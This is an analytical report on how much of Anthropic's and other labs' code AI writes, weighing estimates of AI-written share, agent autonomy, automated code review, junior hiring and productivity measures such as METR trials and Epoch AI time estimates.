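Greenblatt wrote his post for Redwood Research before Anthropic had published any of this. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and about 90% on a minority of teams. He counted a line as merged if it entered a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. His estimate for all useful code was higher, closer to 90% than to 50%, but he warned that this share is hard to measure and that small changes in what is counted could make a big difference, as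 they did for the invented team.

Greenblatt lists five sources. Four are public: Amodei's prediction, two of his later remarks about it, and a claim by an Anthropic employee at a conference. The fifth is private discussion with people at Anthropic. None of the public sources contains the number 50, and most point to a much higher one. Greenblatt's central estimate must therefore come mainly from the private discussions and his own judgement, neither of which anyone else can check.

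The later data give Greenblatt's figure some support. A straight line from 3% in February 2025 to 80% in May 2026, roughly the two ends of Anthropic's own series, passes through about 44% in mid-October 2025, which is close to that figure. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this is only a rough check. But it seems unlikely that the merged share was 90% that October, because it would have had to rise sharply in eight months and then stay level or fall over the next seven, while the models improved and more engineers stopped writing code by hand.

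Greenblatt's choice of merged lines as the main measure is open to dispute. He argues that people who hear a claim about code at a company think of the code its engineers merge, and that Amodei's listeners would have understood his claim that way. Measuring merged lines also avoids counting the throwaway scripts that an agent can easily produce in bulk. But experiments are a large part of what an AI developer does, and the code for them is real work even if it never reaches the shared codebase. Greenblatt would ideally include some kinds of unmerged code, but he settles for merged lines largely because they can be counted.

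### Whether the March 2025 prediction came true

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months, a deadline that passed on 10 September 2025. Whether he was right depends on whose code he meant and which lines are counted.

If he meant all the software in the world, the prediction failed by a wide margin. In September 2025 The Information, a technology news site, asked Claude itself, which gave the prediction an F. Drawing on industry surveys, it estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence also puts the share well below 90%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or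 significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is less than half of the predicted 90%, even though it includes code that AI only assisted with. Even at Google, which builds its own models, the share was only 50% in autumn 2025.

Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the data-analysis startup Julius AI, told The Information he would not be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was much lower for the systems behind it. So AI's share may have reached 90% by the deadline in some kinds of programming but not in software as a whole.

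The worldwide share may have caught up with the prediction later. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blog post written a year after the prediction, says that AI might well have been generating 90% or more of the lines of code produced that day. The blogger had expected to find the prediction laughable, but his eventual complaint was milder: Amodei had made it sound as if AI would simply write the lines programmers used to write. His estimate is an impression, not a count, and EconoTimes notes that the industry-wide share remains unmeasured. The estimate also covers all lines written, including many that nobody keeps.

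Greenblatt applies the prediction only to Anthropic, which he calls the charitable reading. He is probably right, since Anthropic's staff get new models first and have good reason to use them. But this is not certain, because building a language model is less routine than building an online shop, and in 2025 the models were best at routine work. If the prediction covers only Anthropic, it comes closest to being correct when all useful code counts. The AI-written share may then have been near 90% by the deadline, but no published count confirms this or rules it out.

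If only merged lines at Anthropic count, the 90% prediction was wrong. Greenblatt estimates that the AI-written share was about 50% in the month after the deadline, and Amodei's correction to Benioff is consistent with a company-wide share well below 90%.

Amodei told Patel that critics had misread a prediction about lines of code as one about jobs. That is a good answer to critics who judged the prediction by employment, but not to Greenblatt, who counted lines at the company most favourable to the prediction and still got about 50%. In the same interview, Amodei said the prediction had come true "at least at some places", a qualification he did not make in March 2025. This makes the prediction much easier to satisfy, and a few small startups could probably have met that standard before he made the prediction.

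Greenblatt treats Amodei's "three to six months" as a forecast with a midpoint of about four and a half months, which gives the event roughly a 65% chance of happening within six months. Well-calibrated forecasts made at 65% should be wrong about one time in three, so a single miss doesn't show that Amodei's judgement is poor. Greenblatt reckons that his own scepticism would have earned him "a little over 1 bit" of credit against Amodei. One bit is a factor of two, so if Amodei's forecast left a 35% chance of missing the deadline, this implies that Greenblatt would have put that chance a little above 70%.

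He expected the share to reach 90% after nine to 15 months instead, between December 2025 and June 2026. The figures Anthropic's staff have given since then mostly fall inside that period. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted one of them, Boris Cherny's "pretty much 100%". For merged code, this could have been right only if nearly all the lines that Anthropic did not credit to Claude were either made by ordinary tools or missed by the attribution system. He was more likely generalizing from the people around him. For all useful code, including scripts, the leaders' estimates suggest that Anthropic passed 90% by the spring of 2026, and perhaps some months earlier.

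Anthropic has never published a company-wide measurement showing that Claude writes 90% of its merged code alone. If ordinary tools produce at least a ninth of the merged code, Claude was already writing 90% of the rest by May 2026, 14 months after the prediction and within Greenblatt's range. In November 2026, the Spanish news agency Europa Press published a story titled *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* ("Claude already writes 90% of Anthropic's code"). An increase from just over 80% to 90% in six months would not be surprising. But Anthropic's leaders had been using the same number since the spring for merged code and scripts together, so the headline is not enough to show that the merged share has reached 90%.

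## What people still do when the model writes the code

A model can write every line of a program whether an engineer directs it for weeks or gives it a single sentence of instructions. The AI-written share measures authorship, meaning whose text ended up in the code. Autonomy is how much of a task an agent completes without a person correcting it, redirecting it or doing part of the work. Suppose an agent writes all the code in 100 pull requests, and in 88 of them an engineer sends it one message to correct a misunderstanding. The AI-written share is 100%, but the agent worked alone on only 12% of the pull requests.

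Google DeepMind says AI wrote over 75% of its production code, but according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), agents working alone made only 11.9% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. In the other 88%, a person steered the agent or contributed to the change. Google concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research and development, "but humans remain involved".

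The 12% is a share of pull requests and the 75% is a share of code, so subtracting one from the other would not give the share of code that people steered. The changes agents make entirely alone are probably the smallest and most routine ones. If so, they account for less than 12% of the code.

The 88% also covers a wide range of human effort, since it includes changes where an engineer corrected the agent once and changes where an engineer rewrote half of its code. The figure shows that agents rarely work alone, but not how much of the work people do.

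The agent-only share is small, but it rose by more than half in five months. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 50% in the spring of 2030, or around the start of 2028 if it instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Two data points are too few to tell which is more likely.

### Choosing the goal and describing it

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic writes that people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. An engineer can give Claude a vague problem and let it work out an approach. The most senior people at the company decide which problems deserve attention, such as what a team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that Claude still has a large gap to close in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

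Anthropic's study of its own staff, published in December 2025, provides the most detailed evidence on which work people keep. Staff consistently kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. They delegated work to the model that was boring, self-contained or easy to check.

Engineers also have to describe the task to Claude. It lacks much of what they know about their team's code, and explaining that in a prompt can take longer than making the change by hand. One engineer called this the "cold start problem". Another said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for a job of less than ten minutes.

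People were already handing some design work to the model in 2025. Design and planning made up 1% of Claude Code use in February and about 10% in August. The average difficulty of tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. That is roughly the difference between finding out why a program can't load one of its parts and building a system to store frequently used data.

Employees also estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude's help. This included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. It also included fixing small annoyances, which Anthropic calls "papercuts". These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks. Such work makes the AI-written share of code harder to interpret, because code for a dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built raises the share without saving an engineer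 any typing.

When building things takes little effort, people have more to choose between. Anthropic says that by June 2026, employees working with Claude had come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

The 2025 survey may overrepresent Claude's enthusiasts, because 68 of the 132 respondents answered posts in the company's Slack channels and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people. Respondents were also not anonymous, and they were telling their employer about its own product. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. The study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of work people prefer to keep than of how much they keep today.

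### Steering the agent

More than half of the people in that survey said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, although on average they used it in about 60% of their work. Some may have taken the phrase to mean no checking at all, and others to allow light oversight. But engineers also said they worked back and forth with Claude and checked its results, particularly when the task was complex or a mistake would have serious consequences. The survey dates from August 2025, and Greenblatt estimates that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code two months later. AI may therefore have written half of the code while most engineers could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

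Agents have needed less steering since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff had been intervening steadily less often during tasks for a year. It also published success rates for Claude Code sessions at four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

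One task at that level began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

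A model is a sensible judge in some respects, because it can read far more transcripts than people could and apply the same definition to all of them. Corrections are also fairly easy to spot, since the user has to type them. Anthropic warns that changes in the work people bring to Claude can move the success rate in the short term, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 50 points.

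But the judge bases its verdict only on the session. The verdict doesn't account for a bug that customers found two weeks later, or for code the engineer fixed by hand after closing the session. The judge also can't distinguish an engineer who checked the result and was satisfied from one who never read it. If engineers come to trust Claude and check less, they will make fewer corrections and the success rate will rise, even if the work is no better. The judge may also miss the same errors as the agent, since both are Claude models, and Anthropic's report does not compare the judge's verdicts with human ratings of the same sessions.

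Anthropic's 76% and DeepMind's 12% can both be right because they measure different things. A session is often only part of a pull request. If each session has a 76% chance of needing no correction, and the chances are independent, a change that takes five sessions has about a 25% chance of needing none. A person may also contribute to a change when the agent has made no mistake.

Managing agents takes up a growing part of the working day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The ratio excludes agents that run without anyone directing them. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*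 (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage of the study.

Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. So people read only some of it and build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work" and describe human attention as the bottleneck.

IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, reports that 20% of Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 said their work had changed from doing tasks themselves to managing several copies of Claude. One engineer compared this to looking after children who all need attention equally. The article also reports that technical staff spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which Anthropic attributes to the importance of trust and accountability between people.

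Some people lose track of the work they are supposed to be directing. One employee quoted in Anthropic's June report said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Reviewing and approving

By June 2026, human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the number of changes was still growing. Engineers and agents made about 2,500 changes a day to the company's main shared repository in May and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The Claude Code team has a separate repository but faces the same pressure, and it has moved most of the reading to machines. A typical change to Claude Code now goes through these stages:

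| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests and builds the software. A second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it. |
| Automatic checks | A failed test or build blocks the merge. |
| Bug review | Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. |
| Security review | Claude makes a separate pass for security flaws. Unresolved findings from this or the bug review block the merge. |
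| Human approval | A classifier estimates the risk and requires no approver, one or two. |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest main branch with the change applied. |
| Release | Anthropic's employees use the new version first, then customers get it gradually. The team can switch off a new feature or undo a change. |

Changes to some parts of the code always need a human approver. For other changes, the number of human approvers depends on the classifier. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the change's own author. The new system can therefore remove the colleague who reads the author's work in conventional review.

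Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced its automated reviewer as a product, that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By October 2026, however, some changes to Claude Code could merge without a human approver.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes the company as a whole slightly differently in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Clinton writes that Claude Tag merges more than half of all code, while engineers focus on direction and on "owning final approval". For the Claude Code team, at least, this can't mean that a person approves every change, although people may still be responsible for the result.

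The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the automated reviewer. Many human reviews before that must have been little more than a glance and an approval, so replacing some of them may lose less than one might expect.

The Claude Code team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for a person. It also watches for increases in incidents and in reverts, where the team undoes a merged change. Wang explains that if either rises, the team has only moved human time from review to repair.

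From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is good evidence that the new process did not let through a large number of obviously broken changes. But the number of reverts may still have grown. For example, if the team reverted 5% of 1,000 pull requests in June and 3% of 2,000 in September, the share would have fallen by 40% while the number of reverts rose from 50 to 60.

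The revert rate also misses some faults, because the team often fixes a fault with another change or switches off the new feature instead of reverting. If engineers did this more often over the summer, or split their work into smaller pull requests, the revert rate could fall even if the code did not improve.

Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. It found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of these bugs before they reached customers and missed the rest. Catching a third would have been a real gain, because all of them had got past the company's engineers. But the test can't show whether Claude is a better reviewer than a person, since it leaves out every bug that people caught.

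Claude may be worse at finding faults in code that another copy of Claude wrote. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the software developer paddo (2026) objects that every automated reviewer in the Claude Code team's process is the same model that wrote the code. In paddo's own logs, another company's model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and paddo may have used the second model mainly on risky changes. Another review by Claude might also have found some of those bugs. Still, a second model costs little compared with an engineer's time, and 29 out of 51 is high enough to justify testing properly whether adding one helps.

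Automated review also creates work for people, who have to notice when it goes wrong and adjust the system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples from the team's account: a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and an automated reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

Code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code among the team. This is harder to automate, because people learn little from a review they did not read. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. That was probably true of most large codebases long before language models, but each part usually had at least one person who had written it and could explain it.

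### Junior hiring

Anthropic's hiring has shifted towards people who can direct and judge an agent's work. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, and put less weight on specialist knowledge and the ability to write code. Between early 2025 and 2026, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

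Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a company that tripled in size. The number of junior staff probably rose. Technical staff fell from 61% of the workforce to 56%, which Anthropic attributes partly to the normal growth of its business departments. If Anthropic grew from 1,000 employees to 3,000, the number of junior technical staff would have increased from about 128 to about 235. This calculation is rough because the figures cover slightly different periods, but it shows that a falling share doesn't mean that Anthropic replaced its existing juniors with agents.

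There is good evidence that AI caused part of the change. Job postings for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025, around the time several Anthropic engineers stopped writing code by hand. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese report on the study, says that in January 2026 core technical teams began to discuss whether they still needed juniors, after heavy users of Claude found it could do more of their routine coding and bug fixing. In April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI.

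Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains the preference for experience by saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work.

But technology companies were hiring fewer beginners before coding agents could do much. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) reported that new graduates made up 7% of hires at the largest technology companies. The number hired was down 25% from 2023 and more than 50% from 2019, which implies a fall of at least a third by 2023, when chatbots were still new. Although new graduates and junior staff are not quite the same group, Anthropic's 9% looks close to normal for the industry, and the 27% in early 2025 may have been the unusual figure.

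A company that is growing fast, pays well and attracts many applicants can also choose experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. Managers who expect agents to take over junior work may stop hiring juniors before the agents can do it. The hiring data would then reflect the managers' forecasts as well as Claude's abilities.

Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study because it came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if investors believe that agents can do the work of junior engineers. This is little reason to doubt the hiring figures, but it is a reason to be cautious about attributing the decline to AI. Given the timing and the managers' answers, AI probably explains much of the fall in junior postings since December 2025. It is far less clear how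 much of the decline earlier in 2025 it explains.

Hiring fewer junior engineers could eventually make review harder. In the 2025 study, a security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would recognize the flaw. Other employees worried that people who rely on Claude lose the coding skills they need to supervise it. One senior engineer had learned what a correct answer should look like by writing software "the hard way" for years. Anthropic can hire people who gained that experience elsewhere, but only as long as other companies keep training beginners.

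## Whether more code means more engineering done

Anthropic's engineers type much less of their code than they used to, but each merges far more. From 2021 to 2024, the number of lines an engineer merged per day stayed about the same, according to Anthropic's June 2026 report. That number began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when agents began working for longer on their own. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

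Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it does not reward people for writing more lines, so engineers have little reason to pad their code. But agents now write most of the lines, and a model can write more code than a task needs whether or not anyone rewards it for doing so.

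The report also uses inconsistent baselines. Its main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while its introduction compares it with 2021–2025. Output had already risen during 2025, so the eightfold figure can't be exact for both. If engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in each earlier year, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The introduction probably means the years up to the start of 2025. Anthropic published the report on 4 June, so its second-quarter figure covers at most about nine weeks.

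### What the share and the volume show together

An AI-written share of more than 80% sounds as if people must be writing much less code than before. That doesn't follow, because the total has grown so much. If output is m times the old level and the model's share is s, then, as a multiple of the old total:

unattributed lines = m × (1 − s)

With m = 8 and s = 0.8, the result is 1.6, which is an upper limit because Anthropic puts the share above 80%. For every 100 lines an engineer merged in 2024, the engineer now merges 800, and Anthropic's system attributes at least 640 to Claude. That leaves up to 160 lines not attributed to Claude, compared with about 97 in 2024, when Claude's share was in the low single digits.

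| AI-written share | Unattributed lines now, for every 100 lines merged in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 160 |
| 85% | 120 |
| 87.5% | 100 |
| 90% | 80 |
| 95% | 40 |

If 87.5% of the code were attributed to AI, the remaining lines would equal an engineer's full 2024 output. Anthropic's "more than 80%" could be above or below that share, so its figures do not show that people write fewer lines than they did in 2024.

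The two published figures don't show that people write more code, either, because the unattributed lines include files made by ordinary tools and lines of Claude's that the attribution system missed. If tools made 10 of the 100 lines in 2024 and still make a tenth of all lines, they would account for 80 of the 160 unattributed lines. If the system also missed 5% of all lines, that would explain another 40, and people would have typed only the remaining 40, less than half of what they typed in 2024. A fall seems more likely than a rise, but the evidence for it is that several engineers say they no longer type any code, and the two figures can't confirm it.

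The calculation also combines a share for the whole company with an eightfold increase for a typical engineer. A few people who run hundreds of agents could raise the company's total a lot without changing the typical engineer's output. If the company's output per engineer had grown tenfold, the upper limit would be 2.0 instead of 1.6. The share is also for May and the volume for a quarter, but this matters less because May is the quarter's middle month.

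It is also unclear whose output Anthropic counts when an agent prepares a change under a standing instruction. In Anthropic's article *Claude on call*, Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the team that runs the company's automatic tests, states that every pull request has a named human owner. The owner may get credit for lines an agent wrote while the owner was doing something else.

Pull requests have increased much less than lines of code. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day, which gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026) compares to a team going from three a day to five. The eightfold figure for lines came a few months later, so some of the gap reflects growth in between. The rest could be because each pull request had become longer. A pull request is closer than a line to a finished piece of work, but the count still depends on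 how engineers divide their work into requests.

### Why lines can grow faster than value

When code takes less effort to write, people use it for less important things. Suppose an engineer can finish ten tasks a month and chooses the most valuable ones, worth 10 points each. The next ten tasks are worth 5 points each, and the 20 after those are worth 1 point each. With an agent, the engineer finishes all 40 in a month, and the value of the month's work rises from 100 points to 170. If the agent also writes twice as many lines per task as the engineer used to, the engineer merges eight times as much code and finishes four times as many tasks, but produces only 1.7 times as much value.

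The numbers are invented, but the number of tasks grows faster than their value whenever people were already doing their most important work first. Some of the extra work at Anthropic is the kind staff would otherwise have skipped, such as dashboards and small repairs.

An agent may also use more lines for the same job. It may add comments and tests, check for errors that can't occur, or write a new function where an engineer who knew the codebase would have reused an old one. Tests are useful, but the fiftieth test of a simple function adds little to the first ten. A person or an agent then has to review every extra line, run it, and keep it working when the code around it changes. An engineer who replaces 1,000 tangled lines with 200 clear ones has improved the software, but a count of added lines would include only the 200.

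A line count can also miss valuable work. In *Claude on call*, Malhotra describes a colleague's message at ten in the evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Investigating this would once have taken an hour. Malhotra asked Claude, which traced the problem to a setting that had changed that morning and said it was safe to change back. The colleague did so, possibly without adding a line of code, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was normal.

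Because of such cases, the true gain could in principle be larger than the increase in lines of code. This is unlikely when the volume is eight times what it was, and Anthropic doesn't argue for it.

### Work that did get better

The most impressive example in Anthropic's report is from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that together made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The errors affected the interface through which other software sends requests to Anthropic's models. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

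That estimate is believable. Four years is about 1,000 working days, which allows a little more than a day for each fix, and fixing unfamiliar code is slow. But nobody at Anthropic had spent four years on these errors, presumably because the company had better uses for an engineer. The repairs were therefore probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time, even if making them by hand would have taken that long. How much customers gained depends on how common the errors were, which Anthropic does not report.

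OpenAI also has evidence from how often its researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI says attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the questions. Researchers would probably have kept asking people for help if the agents' answers had not worked. This evidence is more convincing than a line count because it does not depend on how much code anyone wrote, but it covers only one part of the job.

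The quality of the extra code is harder to establish. Anthropic judges code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. It cites the falling number of interventions as evidence that the code works, but relies on staff opinion for the second criterion. Staff do not all agree, but many think Claude's code was worse than human-written code at Anthropic in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. Anthropic expects it to be better within a year.

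A highlighted sentence in the same report leaves out "many believe" and states the equality as a fact. A better test would have engineers rate code without knowing who wrote it. The staff's opinions are still useful evidence, since they work with the code every day and did not overpraise Claude's work in 2025. But engineers who have not written code for months have less and less recent human work to compare Claude's with. They also read only some of what their agents produce.

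Even if Claude's code has the same number of faults per line as an engineer's, eight times as many lines would contain eight times as many faults. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, reports that the company's merges on the busiest weekdays roughly doubled as the AI-written share passed 80%, and that incidents grew about in proportion. The Claude Code team did better over the summer of 2026, when the share of its changes that it had to revert fell. To keep the number of faults constant while producing eight times as much code, a company would have to cut faults per line to an eighth or catch far more of them before release.

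### What Anthropic's researchers estimate

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that staff could already use, compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

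The last condition makes this a better question than most, because respondents have to leave out the dashboards and other extras that people tend to build when code is easy to produce. The comparison with no AI at all is harder to answer, since it means imagining working as they did years earlier on projects they have since planned around having an agent. Because the baseline is no AI, the fourfold figure also includes staff's gains from earlier models, so Mythos Preview accounts for only part of it.

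An earlier survey of 16 people at Anthropic asked about Claude Opus 4.6. The median answer was twice as much output, and the answers ranged from 1.3 to eight times. With so few people and such a wide range, the difference between the two medians is poor evidence of how much the newer model added.

Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than four times, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the details of the question, and because METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still finds the claim plausible and in line with its other observations. One of these is the eightfold rise in lines, which Anthropic says overstates the gain, so the agreement between the two adds little support for the claim.

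Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, had also mentioned a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the company meant. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI completely if each of its technical employees could work four hours for every hour they work now, without getting tired. The post's author would expect much faster AI progress if that were true.

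This is a demanding test, and many of the people who answered "four times" probably meant something weaker, such as finishing a typical coding task in a quarter of the time. If coding used to take half their week, and the meetings and decisions that filled the other half take as long as ever, they get through the week's work only 1.6 times as fast. The poll asked about output, which should have included the slower parts, but people may have thought first of the tasks that had changed most. Even if the staff overestimated by a factor of two, they would still be producing twice as much as without AI, which is a very large gain for skilled work.

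### What trials and time estimates show

The research that made Anthropic cautious about its poll began with a trial in early 2025. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

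The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Although they knew their own projects well, they believed that it had made them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It describes models from before Claude 4, used by people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to offer them. The misjudgement may have outlasted the slowdown, because better models don't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

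METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and more developers, starting in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that the new data are unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. This probably makes the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI halves the working time of five developers and makes no difference to five others. The average saving is 25%. If the first five refuse to work without AI and drop out, the experiment will find no saving.

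Some people nevertheless reported that the follow-up showed an 18% productivity boost. Bowley objects that METR did not conclude this. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These speedups are far below a fourfold gain, but the sample had probably lost many of the people who gained most, and the developers used older models than the one Anthropic asked about.

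METR, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. So the best-known trial of AI coding tools can no longer support the claim that they slow experts down, and its successor doesn't establish how much they help.

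Because trials are becoming impractical, researchers have turned to estimating how long finished work would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) defines a time savings factor as the estimated time for a task without AI divided by the estimated time with it. A job that takes one hour with an agent and would have taken ten hours without one has a factor of ten. The factor equals the productivity uplift only if the person would have spent the ten hours. If they would have skipped the job or done a simpler version, the uplift is smaller.

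The research group Epoch AI applied a similar method to the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. Three AI models from different companies estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 merged pull requests. Epoch AI told the models that size is a weak signal, because a 500-line renaming can be quick while a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day. It used the middle estimate, spread the hours over the days people had worked on the change, and added up each day's total for 41 core contributors.

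| Quarter | Days of work by core contributors | Days worth 12 hours or more | Days worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025, from mid-April | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026, to mid-June | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody could do 24 hours' work by hand in a day. In Epoch AI's headline comparison, the share of days with that much work rose from 2% in the first quarter to 8% in the last, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, which has four times as much data, the share rose about twelvefold. Most of the rise came in 2026, when output at Anthropic was also growing fastest.

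The table also shows that 75% of days in the latest quarter produced less than 12 hours' worth of work. If an unaided engineer completes three hours' worth of merged code on a normal day, an eightfold gain would raise a typical day's output to 24 hours' worth, and only 8% of days reached that. The contributors may have worked on other OpenAI code on the same days, which would make these totals too low.

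The estimates are rough. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, although the models ranked the changes very similarly by size. METR had found that model estimates based on full transcripts were usually within a factor of two or three of human ones, but Epoch AI gave its models only the code changes and their descriptions. Epoch AI treats its results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Its data are good evidence that the best days have become much more productive, but weaker evidence about the average day.

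OpenAI also tracks how much code its researchers change. Its November 2026 report lists lines of code changed as one of three research outputs, alongside experiments and an index of its models' capabilities. It lists the use of agents as an input.

However, lines of code and model capabilities are very different kinds of output. A researcher can change 10,000 lines to test an idea that fails, and a better model may depend on a change of ten lines. OpenAI itself said in its September report that data on the amount of code is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it tracks research progress. OpenAI found that researchers were contributing code faster, but expected overall progress to speed up less, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of their time.

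### The strain on shared systems

More code also adds load to the systems that all engineers share, such as source control, the software that stores code and combines everyone's changes. Anthropic reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that source control became its biggest development bottleneck as daily merges grew more than tenfold. The company moved to its own system in five months.

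Other companies face the same pressure. GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic's report. At that rate it would record about 14 billion in a year. The world's programmers are unlikely to have become 14 times as productive in so short a time, but GitHub has to store every commit regardless.

Anthropic's automated tests have come under even more strain. *Agentic coding is straining CI*, which the company published in September 2026, reports that the number of jobs in its testing system grew 25-fold in six months. Much of this growth probably came from having more changes to test, since daily changes to the main repository grew about twelvefold between May and September.

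A company with a large codebase can't run every test on every change, so it uses a program to select the tests that a change might affect. Faults get through if the program selects too few tests, but selecting too many overloads the computers and makes engineers wait. Anthropic patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution.

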